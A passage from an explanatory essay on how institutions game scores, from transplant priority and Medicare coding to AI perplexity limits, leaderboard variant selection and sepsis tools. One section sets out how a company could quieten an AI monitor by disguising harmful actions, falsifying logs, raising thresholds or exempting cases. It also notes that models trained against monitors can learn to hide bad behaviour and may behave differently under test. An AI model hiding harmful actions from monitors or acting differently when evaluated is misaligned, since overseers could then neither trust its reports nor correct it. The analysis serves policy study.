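Hu and colleagues find that subsidizing the group with higher costs can leave both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the regulator has set the threshold at 65 because it cares most about not rejecting deserving people. It then pays a subsidy that lowers the second group's cost to 0.1 a point, which lets it raise the threshold to 70 and make no mistakes. An applicant from the second group with a true score of 65 used to pass at no cost and must now pay 0.5. In the first group, applicants between 60 and 65 pay 0.5 more than before, and those between 55 and 60 no longer pass. The regulator's decisions improve,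 but no applicant in either group is better off.

### Gaming, improvement and causes

In these examples, changing the record never changes what the applicant deserves. A hospital can also respond to a rule by treating its patients better, which Miller and colleagues call improvement rather than gaming.

"Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise" proves that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without knowing what causes what. Suppose that hospitals with more nurses have better survival. More nurses may save lives, or successful hospitals may find it easier to recruit. Now suppose that a computer program could take such data, together with the cost of changing each input, and either produce a rule that would improve survival or report that none exists. If the program were told that hospitals can change their staffing for free and can't change anything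 else, it would produce a rule if staffing affects survival and report that none exists if it doesn't. Its output would therefore show the direction of cause, which correlations alone generally can't reveal. A regulator needs an experiment, or other evidence about causes, before it can know that rewarding hospitals for hiring nurses will help patients.

Whether a rule encourages improvement or gaming depends on how hard its inputs are to change, as well as on what causes the outcome. An exam makes pupils learn if studying is easier than cheating, even though exam marks don't cause knowledge. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule uses only an input that has no effect on the outcome and still encourages improvement, because changing the input together with its cause is easier than changing it alone.

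Priority scores fit this framework awkwardly. A doctor who leaves a liver patient's failing kidneys untreated raises both the patient's MELD score and their risk of death. Since the outcome has changed along with the score, this isn't gaming by the formal test. It would even count as "improvement" if that term covered harmful changes in the outcome. A regulator that gives priority to people in danger therefore has to worry about responses that increase the danger, as well as those that only raise the score.

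*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can choose between a trick and real improvement. Improvement takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. Both have uncertain effects in the model, but this simplified example treats them as fixed. Suppose a trick takes 0.2 units of effort and adds 5 points, while studying takes 0.6 units, adds 15 points and makes the person deserving. With the threshold at 60, people between 55 and 60 use the trick, and people between 45 and 55 study. If the regulator raises the threshold to 65, people between 60 and 65 use the trick, which does little harm because they already deserve to pass. Those between 50 and 60 now have to study. Everyone who passes then deserves to, but people between 45 and 50 give up.

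This result is hopeful because a regulator that only wants to avoid mistakes also encourages people to improve. But it depends on gaming being less effective than real improvement. In the simulation by Sjoding and colleagues, relabelling pneumonia patients moved many hospitals from worse than the median to better, and few hospitals could expect better treatment to help their ranking so much so quickly. If gaming is more effective, a stricter threshold favours those willing to do it.

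### Refitting the rule to new data

A regulator who doesn't know the manipulation costs can refit its model to the latest data each year and hope that the model eventually stops changing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process, which it calls retraining. A prediction is performative if it affects the data it is supposed to predict, and the paper treats strategic classification as a special case. A model is stable if refitting it to the data that results from its use gives the same model.

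Whether retraining reaches a stable rule depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is how far the data move when the rule changes slightly. The second, γ, is how sharply the model's error curves upwards around the best fit. The third, β, is how strongly a change in the data pulls on the fitted rule. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. Retraining therefore converges to the rule if the governed parties respond weakly enough to each change.

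If institutions respond strongly to a prediction, repeatedly updating it may never produce a stable result. For example, an auditor might publish a prediction of the share of records that will be false. If the prediction is below one half, the auditor relaxes and every record turns out false; otherwise, the auditor checks everything and every record turns out true. An auditor who always predicts last year's result will swing between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with the same mathematics, in which the best constant prediction is one half and no prediction is stable.

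Even when retraining settles, it may settle on a poor rule. In the applicant example, with whole-number scores and the same number of people at each score, the regulator starts with a threshold of 60 and later learns who deserved to pass. Most people with a recorded 60 did not, since their true scores went as low as 50, so the regulator raises the threshold to 61. The same thing happens at each threshold up to 64. At 65, the people with a recorded 65 have true scores from 55 to 65, and those at six of these eleven scores deserve to pass. Rejecting the whole group would cause more mistakes than accepting it, so the regulator stops there, even though a threshold of 70 would cause no mistakes.

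The regulator in this example can't discover the better rule from its own data, because it has never seen how people would respond to a threshold of 70. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable rules to echo chambers, because the data such a rule produces never contradict it. The gap between a stable rule and the best one can be much larger than in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable rule is also the worst one available. But Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable rules lie close to the best one when the error function is well behaved and people respond weakly to the rule, so retraining is most trustworthy where gaming is a minor problem.

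"Best" here refers only to the model's prediction error. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely and the prediction more accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting people as they are) from steering (pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict). A regulator could reduce its prediction error by steering without making patients better off.

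Medicare's readmissions penalty is a real case of retraining. Once CMS has refitted its model to fuller records, it has no reason in the data to change anything, although every hospital has to keep up the extra coding. The payment formula for Medicare Advantage mostly avoids this cycle because CMS fits it on people in Traditional Medicare. But this also means that refitting doesn't correct the formula as private insurers code more.

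Newer work asks what happens when the response is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome depends partly on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's own prediction. With a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero, the update is

next prediction = (stable signal + influence × current prediction) / (1 + penalty)

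Suppose the signal is 1, the influence is 2 and the first prediction is 1. Without a penalty, retraining gives predictions of 3, 7 and 15, and they keep growing. With a penalty of 4, it gives 0.6, 0.44 and 0.376, and the predictions settle at one third. An item with twice the signal settles at two thirds. Both final predictions are too low but in the right order, and Hardt concludes that retraining can preserve rankings even when the absolute numbers are wrong.

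A preserved ranking would help a waiting list, which needs only the order, more than a payer, which needs the right amount. But the ranking is safe only if everyone has the same influence over their score. Suppose one party has a signal of 1.0 and an influence of 2, and another has a signal of 1.1 and an influence of 1. By Hardt's formula for unequal influence, the first settles at 0.33 and the second at 0.28, which reverses their order. Insurers and hospitals differ a great deal in how much they can move their scores, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the rankings staying correct.

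Another approach is to choose randomly among several rules instead of seeking a single stable one. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that holds however strongly the data respond to the rule. If a regulator keeps adjusting its rule by a suitable learning method, a random choice among all the rules it has used is approximately stable, meaning that no single fixed rule would have done much better on the data this mixture produces. This shows that an approximately stable mixture exists, but a hospital that has to plan for next year might reasonably object to a rule chosen at random.

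### Rationing organs by treatment

In the threshold examples, one applicant's success takes nothing from the others, but organs are scarce, so a centre that moves one patient up the waiting list moves others down. *Rationing through Classification* (Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer, 2024) models this case with sicker patients, who benefit from an intensive treatment while they wait, and healthier patients, whom the treatment harms. The planner can see who gets the treatment but not who is sicker. It promises a share k of the organs to treated patients and the rest to untreated ones, then draws lots within each group.

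Take 30 sicker patients, 70 healthier ones and 40 organs. Any patient with an organ gets a value of 10. A healthier patient without an organ gets 6 if untreated and 5 if treated. If only the sicker patients take the treatment, a treated patient's chance of an organ is 40k/30 and an untreated patient's chance is 40(1 − k)/70. A healthier patient will stay untreated as long as

6 + 4 × 40(1 − k)/70 ≥ 5 + 5 × 40k/30

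The largest share that satisfies this is k* = 0.367. The 30 sicker patients then get 14.7 organs, only a little more than the 12 they would get if everyone had an equal chance. Their chance of getting one is 49%, compared with 36% for the others. If the treatment did more harm and lowered a healthier patient's value to 4, k* would rise to 0.417 and the sicker patients would get 16.7. A planner can give more priority to patients on a treatment when healthier patients have a stronger reason to avoid it.

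Promising more than k* leaves the sicker patients with fewer organs. If the planner promises half of the organs to treated patients in the original example, about 12 healthier patients take the treatment, and the sicker patients get 14.3 organs instead of 14.7. If the planner reserves every organ for treated patients, all 100 take the treatment. The sicker patients then get 12 organs, the same as in a plain lottery, and the treatment has harmed 70 people. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that k* always gives the sicker patients the most organs and produces the greatest total benefit, as long as each patient decides separately.

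In practice, transplant centres choose the treatments. When a centre gives an unneeded treatment to a healthier patient, that patient competes with everyone else in the treated group, including the centre's own sicker patients. The fewer the centres, the more of the people harmed are the centre's own. Gaming then pays less, so the planner can promise treated patients a larger share without provoking it. To put numbers on this, suppose a sicker patient without an organ gets 4.5 if treated and 3 if not. The largest safe share is then:

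| Who decides on treatment | Largest safe share, k* | Organs for the 30 sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient | 0.367 | 14.7 |
| Ten centres | 0.383 | 15.3 |
| Three centres | 0.439 | 17.6 |

An exception can arise when there are few centres. The model then sometimes has an equilibrium, which the researchers call inversion, in which centres treat healthier patients and leave some sicker ones untreated. If rivals have crowded the treated group, a centre may improve its sickest patients' odds by leaving them untreated, and it may treat its healthier patients so that they don't compete with the sickest. In the researchers' computations, this happened mainly when organs were plentiful and the treatment made little difference to healthier patients. Nothing in the transplant cases resembles inversion.

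### Where the models' assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that the regulator knows how difficult, expensive or risky each kind of manipulation is. Real regulators have to guess, and a rule can also weaken the deterrents to gaming it. Giving ECMO patients high priority shortened their waits, which probably made ECMO a less dangerous way to gain priority.

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) drops the assumption that manipulation costs are fixed and known, and lets future costs depend on the regulator's present decisions. It cites evidence that lax oversight can make gaming cheaper. Medicare Advantage seems to fit. During years of weak audits, insurers built up the staff, contractors and software for reviewing charts, so each additional diagnosis now costs less to find. A regulator who tolerates a little gaming because it looks expensive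 may therefore reduce the cost of future gaming.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) show in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that a regulator can learn a good rule without knowing which changes to records are possible, provided the true pattern of manipulation belongs to a limited set of candidates and each party has only a limited number of alternative records to choose from. When cases arrive one at a time, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives if the regulator sees each true record before choosing its rule, but can grow in direct proportion to the number of alternatives if it sees the record only afterwards. With 64 alternatives, the factors are about 6 and 64. This is a theoretical reason to value records that nobody has yet had a motive to change, such as the diagnoses of people who have just left Traditional Medicare.

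A second assumption is that the governed party knows the rule and responds to it correctly. Hiding the rule may not stop the gaming. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people who can't see a rule will still try to satisfy it, and Hardt and colleagues add that secrets leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. In the hospital cases, the rules are mostly public but people misunderstand them, as when surgeons refuse high-risk kidneys because they wrongly fear that accepting them will hurt their rating. A regulator that calculates the best response to its rule would miss this harm, because the rule itself gives surgeons no reason to refuse the kidneys.

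The basic model also treats responses as independent, so one party's gaming doesn't change what another has to do. This assumption fails whenever institutions compete for a fixed supply or the regulator compares them with one another. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer account for the competition over organs, but they assume that all centres have the same mix of patients and the same costs. The independence assumption also fails for hospital readmission penalties, because each hospital's ratio depends on what other hospitals record.

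The basic game has only one round. Insurers took time to learn which diagnoses still paid after CMS revised its model in 2014, and coding then increased faster. A regulator who measures gaming in the first year of a new rule may therefore underestimate it. Perdomo and colleagues allow for many rounds, but in their model the same rule always produces the same data, however long it has been in force. In all these models, the governed parties can respond only by changing their data or behaviour. Real insurers can also lobby to change the rule, as they did when CMS proposed to refit the payment model for 2027.

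### How the predictions compare with the evidence

The models predict gaming best when it is easy and legal. They predict that nearly everyone will respond when a rule rewards an easy change. Consistent with this, 91 of 96 American heart centres listed significantly more patients in the top statuses after 2018 than their earlier practice implied. The models also predict that institutions close to a threshold will respond more than those far from it, as Ng found at kidney centres.

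The prediction about competition has good support in American transplantation. Parker and colleagues found more potential overtreatment of heart patients where several centres competed, and this finding motivated the rationing model. The pattern disappeared after 2018, which also fits the theory if wider sharing of hearts had brought competition to isolated centres.

Other evidence fits less well. In the rationing model, giving patients too much priority for the treatment they receive takes organs away from sicker patients. Snyder found that competing liver centres overused intensive care, but that this hardly changed who received the livers. The centres had mostly favoured their sickest patients, as the model predicts, but a planner relying on the model might have expected more harm to patients further down the list.

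Larger rewards don't always bring more gaming. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin attributed the change in recorded severity at hospitals with electronic records to easier coding, not to higher payment. A model that includes the difficulty of changing a score can account for this, but a regulator looking only at the size of the rewards would have missed it.

The German liver scandal is the hardest case for these models to explain. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that centres with the same patients and the same deterrents to lying should behave alike. Yet auditors found systematic falsification at only four of the 24 German programmes. The obvious explanation is that doctors at the other 20 were more strongly deterred from lying by their consciences, their colleagues or their fear of getting caught.

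That is very likely true, but it also exposes a weakness of the theory. One can explain any amount of honesty afterwards by assuming that the manipulation cost was high. To predict gaming, a regulator would need to measure that cost in advance, and it is much harder to find out how many doctors are willing to falsify a record than to find out the price of a balloon pump.

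## AI developers and deployers under predictive scores and monitors

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how capable advanced AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes these limits as a starting point for shared safety standards. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

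Under such a limit, a developer would supply the number used to decide whether it may go further, much as a transplant centre supplies the data used to rank its patients. Unusually, a developer close to the limit gains when the score understates what its model can do, whereas a transplant centre gains when a score exaggerates how ill its patients are.

### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining.

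To compute it, the developer runs the model on text that it has not seen. At each point the model gives some probability, p, to the token that actually comes next, and its error there is −ln(p). The average error is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and

perplexity = e^(average error per token)

A loss of 1.2 gives a perplexity of 3.32, and a loss of 1.1 gives 3.00. Lower numbers are better. A perplexity of 3 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

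overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses that Pachocki disclosed. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki argues that most of the techniques used in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. If so, perplexity should track general ability however a developer builds its models, even if AI does most of the building. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

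The main alternative has been to track computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow progress by tracking who was buying scarce chips and energy, as long as scale was the main source of new abilities. But developers keep building better models with the same computing power. For this reason, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

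A regulator could measure a model's perplexity exactly and still not know which abilities it was permitting, because no table links perplexity to abilities the way one links a MELD score to a patient's chance of dying within three months. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki says he does not know which abilities will appear at the next level and that developers may not be testing for them today.

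Altman and Brockman's principles don't include a number either. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki, who published figures that help OpenAI's competitors and asked for a concrete first limit. But developers have not yet agreed on a limit, so there is none to break.

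### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own losses and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The measure misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on a combined score for ability, and Lorica supplies the comparison of losses for o3:

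| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

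Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models did overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies fully to them, and companies facing a real limit would put more effort into the training that it did not cover.

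Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the number. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker, and Kaplan thinks they would give up almost nothing by doing so. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur.

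A milder version would be harder to notice. Take a model with a loss of 0.76, whose developer trains it to treat one token in every hundred as nearly impossible, with a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens produces an error of 20.7. If the model predicts everything else as well as before, its loss becomes

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 0.96

On paper, a model good enough for groundbreaking mathematics would now fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

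Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 120. If the developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.2 and the perplexity is 3.32. If it splits the passage into 120 tokens, the loss is 1.0 and the perplexity is 2.72, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit on perplexity per token. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would solve this problem.

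Other changes are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues mention developers who train a model to predict several tokens at once or use data that happen to worsen its perplexity. A company might have good technical reasons for either. American liver centres could likewise defend almost any intensive-care admission as a precaution.

The basic model of strategic classification gives no weight to inputs that cost nothing to change. If Kaplan is right about the cost, a limit on self-reported perplexity would be worth little. Larsen and colleagues are more optimistic because manipulation cost includes the risk of getting caught. Auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But Pachocki did not say who would do this auditing.

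Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, where Anthropic sees a greater risk that a model learns to act against its makers' intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A developer that responded in this way would still report its perplexity accurately, but its models would become more capable, and perhaps less safe, through training that the limit did not cover.

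Developers could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or the industry relaxed it, and that competitors could steal the methods in the meantime.

Anthropic may have a commercial interest in opposing a measure that puts its own models closer to the limit. But Kaplan's comparison uses OpenAI's models, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still think a simple limit on perplexity would be better than none, if a reasonable third party enforces it and the industry improves it over time. That seems right as long as developers treat the limit as a first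 attempt and don't use it as a reason to avoid other limits.

All of these predictions about gaming are forecasts, because no developer has yet had to work under a perplexity limit.

### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

There is better evidence of what developers do when a score affects their reputation. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask a question, compare two unnamed models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high scores when they release new products.

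*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could privately test many unreleased variants and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before releasing Llama 4.

Selecting the highest-scoring variant can raise a developer's score even if all the variants are equally good. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. If luck shifts scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will on average score about 20 points above its true level.

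Private testing also gives a company more conversations and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. In an experiment, training on the site's data raised a model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model did not improve comparably on a test of general knowledge, so it had mostly become better at the kind of question the site's visitors ask.

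LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading analysis. It said that any developer could submit models, and that choosing to test more often was not unfair to rivals. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public could not use.

Part of this defence is convincing. A company that tries 27 versions and releases the best one may really have improved its product, and new votes after the release gradually remove the effect of luck on the score. But many people see the score on release day, when that effect is largest, and they can't judge the score without knowing how many versions the company tried.

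LMArena said it would state openly in its policy that companies may test several variants, and would mark retired models more clearly. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the winner's score would remain provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena did not accept the researchers' main demand, that companies no longer be allowed to withdraw the scores of variants they had tested.

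Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena for its Llama 4 Maverick model, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download later ranked 32nd. The German doctors who sent in another patient's blood made a similar substitution, but they hid it, while Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer and tightened its own rules.

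### How a company can quieten a monitor

Pachocki would let developers pass the first limit once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A monitor is a model that scores an AI system's outputs or actions for the chance that something is wrong and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If permission to continue depends on monitoring, developers have a reason to make its results look good.

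Consider a company whose AI agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which 200 are harmful. Its monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions and raises false alarms on 1% of the others. The company could reduce the number of alarms in several ways:

| What the company changes | Kind of gaming | Alarms | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1,158 | 160 |
| The system, so that the monitor recognises only 20% of its harmful actions | Score-driven treatment | 1,038 | 40 |
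| The logs, which now describe half of the harmful actions as harmless | Falsification | 1,079 | 81 |
| The threshold, so that the monitor catches 50% of harmful actions and flags 0.2% of the others | Selection | 300 | 100 |
| The cases, by exempting a tenth of all actions, including half of the harmful ones | Selection | 979 | 80 |

A company that changes its system to satisfy the monitor resembles a hospital that inserts a balloon pump to improve a patient's place on the transplant waiting list, since both make a real change for the sake of the measure. The company's change would count as improvement if its agents did less harm as a result, but researchers have found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Raising the threshold counts as selection because it removes borderline cases from the total, as when a hospital keeps a returning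 patient under observation instead of admitting them.

Most alarms in this example are false, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of how much harm the monitor is catching. The disguised behaviour lets 160 harmful actions through instead of 40 but reduces the alarms by only a tenth. The higher threshold is far less dangerous, but it removes three quarters of the alarms, so a regulator who looked only at their number would be most suspicious of it.

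The company could also defend the higher threshold, which raises the share of alarms that concern a harmful action from about one in seven to one in three. Staff who spend less time on false alarms may investigate the remaining alarms more carefully.

A developer usually controls how the AI system behaves, while the deployer, the company that uses it, often controls the logs and decides which activities the monitor covers. Each can therefore blame the other when the monitor misses something. A deployer may have good reasons to leave some activities out, such as customers' privacy.

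The claim that companies will game monitors to mislead regulators is still a forecast, and it lacks the kind of evidence that exists for leaderboards. The medical cases suggest looking first for generous thresholds and exemptions, which are likely to be more common than false logs. Nearly all American heart centres responded by changing treatment when the change was legal and easy to justify, whereas few German liver programmes systematically falsified records.

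### Hospitals that judge their own AI

A hospital that deploys clinical AI also keeps the medical records that show whether the AI was right. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance recommending that hospitals monitor AI tools after installing them. The guidance is voluntary, including its recommendation that hospitals report safety problems confidentially.

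Some duties are binding. American hospitals must report a death to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration if a medical device may have caused or contributed to it. Since February 2026, American quality rules for device makers have followed an international standard that requires them to gather feedback on products in use. The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems and keep their logs for at least six months, although these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. In each case, the developer or regulator depends heavily on what the hospital notices and records. Many clinical AI tools do not count as medical devices.

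The share of sepsis cases that an AI tool appears to catch depends on which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Suppose 100 patients develop it and the tool warns doctors about 60 of them, or 60%. If staff record 20 of the missed patients as having only pneumonia, the figure rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the tool's warnings instead lead doctors to diagnose sepsis in another 20 borderline patients, it rises to 80 out of 120, or 67%. The tool is no better in either case, and either increase can happen without anyone intending to inflate the figure.

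Good treatment can make the tool look worse, which is an example of performative prediction. If doctors respond to the warnings with early antibiotics and prevent sepsis in 15 of the 60 patients, the tool has caught only 45 of the remaining 85 cases, or 53%. A hospital that judged the tool by this number might switch it off, even though the number fell because the warnings helped doctors prevent sepsis.

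The choice of which predictions to count can matter even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined a widely used sepsis tool at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 62% of the time when only predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis were counted. It did little better than chance before doctors had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful. The tool had apparently been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

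Kamran and colleagues did not accuse anyone of gaming, but a hospital or developer that wanted a good result could choose the period that made its tool look best and still describe that period accurately. It now has only a modest reason to do so, since hospitals are seldom paid according to how well their AI performs. The incentive would be much stronger if insurers paid more for tools with good results, or if a hospital had to stop using a money-saving tool after a poor result.

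### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

An auditor can give an AI model a thousand new questions in an afternoon and repeat any test whose result looks odd. The transplant registry has to wait a year to learn whether an organ still works, and small programmes may do too few transplants for anyone to separate skill from luck. Repeated testing should make AI scores more reliable, but it also makes it easier to select a favourable score. A developer can test 27 variants of a model and report the best result, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patients 27 times.

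Researchers detected much of the gaming in medicine by comparing many institutions. Medicare compares more than 2,800 hospitals, and Parker could measure how 96 heart centres departed from their earlier practice. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If all of them overstated their perplexity, there would be no honest majority to compare them with, and differences between their methods could hide a lot of gaming. But with so few companies, inspectors could examine each one closely, as German auditors did with the liver programmes.

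AI also changes much faster than hospital care. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast in one two-year period as in the two years before it. Medicare's first sepsis penalties will arrive more than three years after the first patients they cover went home. That delay may be tolerable for hospitals, but an AI developer would have replaced the model several times before the penalty arrived. Regulators would also have little time to learn how companies were gaming one rule before they needed another.

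An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a patient's creatinine level does not change because the transplant network is measuring it. Volkswagen's engineers had to program diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone planning it. In the passage that Davidmanheim reproduces, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as their perplexity falls, and expects the main ways of auditing them to become less effective. A developer could then run every test honestly, report every result and still give the regulator a misleading score.

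## Designs that make scores harder to game

Many scores in the medical cases gave heavy weight to facts that the governed institution could change. The most direct remedy is to give those facts less weight.

### Less weight on inputs the institution controls

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, calculate how much less. In their model, a regulator wants its decision to match an institution's true value but sees only the institution's record:

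record = true value + weight × gaming ability

decision = constant + weight × record

The more a regulator's decision depends on institutions' records, the more each institution inflates its own. If all institutions inflated their records equally, the regulator could subtract the same amount from each. But some are better at gaming or more willing to do it, so the regulator can't tell whether a good record reflects quality or gaming.

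In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, true values and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. If the constant removes the average inflation, the average squared error of the decisions is (1 − weight)² + weight⁴:

| Weight on the record | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the record) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (full weight) | 1.00 |

A regulator that fitted its model to records from before the score mattered would choose a weight of 1, and its decisions would be no better than if it had ignored the records. If it kept refitting the model, it could settle at 0.68. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because moving slightly below 0.68 hardly worsens the fit but makes the records more accurate.

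The regulator then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though its own data will seem to support a higher one. Institutions game less at 0.59, so a statistician who refitted the model would recommend 0.74. That change would cut the error on the existing records from 0.29 to 0.26, but the error would rise to 0.37 once institutions responded to the new weight.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the idea to scores with several inputs. The best score gives some inputs less weight than their predictive value warrants, and gives others more so that the score stays correct on average. Ball also finds that it helps if one body computes the score and another makes the decision without seeing the inputs. A decision-maker who saw the inputs would be tempted to weight them by predictive value, and institutions would anticipate this.

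The best field evidence for leaving out inputs that can be manipulated comes from the American liver reform of 2002. Centres used intensive care much less once it stopped counting towards priority. The US Candidate Risk Score would similarly ignore balloon pumps. But an input that can be manipulated may still contain real information. If it is left out, patients whose illness shows up mainly in that input will get less priority than they need, even if their doctors never gamed the score.

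For AI, this design would mean relying less on a perplexity figure the developer computes and more on tests of what the model can do. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight on an input falls towards zero as the input becomes easier to game. A developer could also game ability tests, by training a model to do badly on them.

### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

A regulator can choose the right weights only if it knows how people will respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this in a field experiment in Nairobi (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. It imitated the apps of lenders who use phone data to decide how much to lend. At the time, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind.

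In some weeks, the researchers paid everyone the same amount, to see how people normally used their phones. In others, they paid each participant for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as receiving calls. Their estimates imply that a reward of one US cent per text would get a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts a week, but one cent per call would add only about two calls. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone near the top of the range finding it twice as easy as someone near the bottom.

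The researchers then built two kinds of formula to predict traits such as income and intelligence. They fitted the standard kind to people's normal behaviour and the robust kind to the way people were likely to behave once the formula determined their pay. For income, the robust formula put almost three quarters less weight on outgoing texts than the standard one, but kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

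Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as a high income. Some of them saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out what each behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error, meaning the gap between what the formula paid people and what their actual traits warranted:

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
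|---|---|---|
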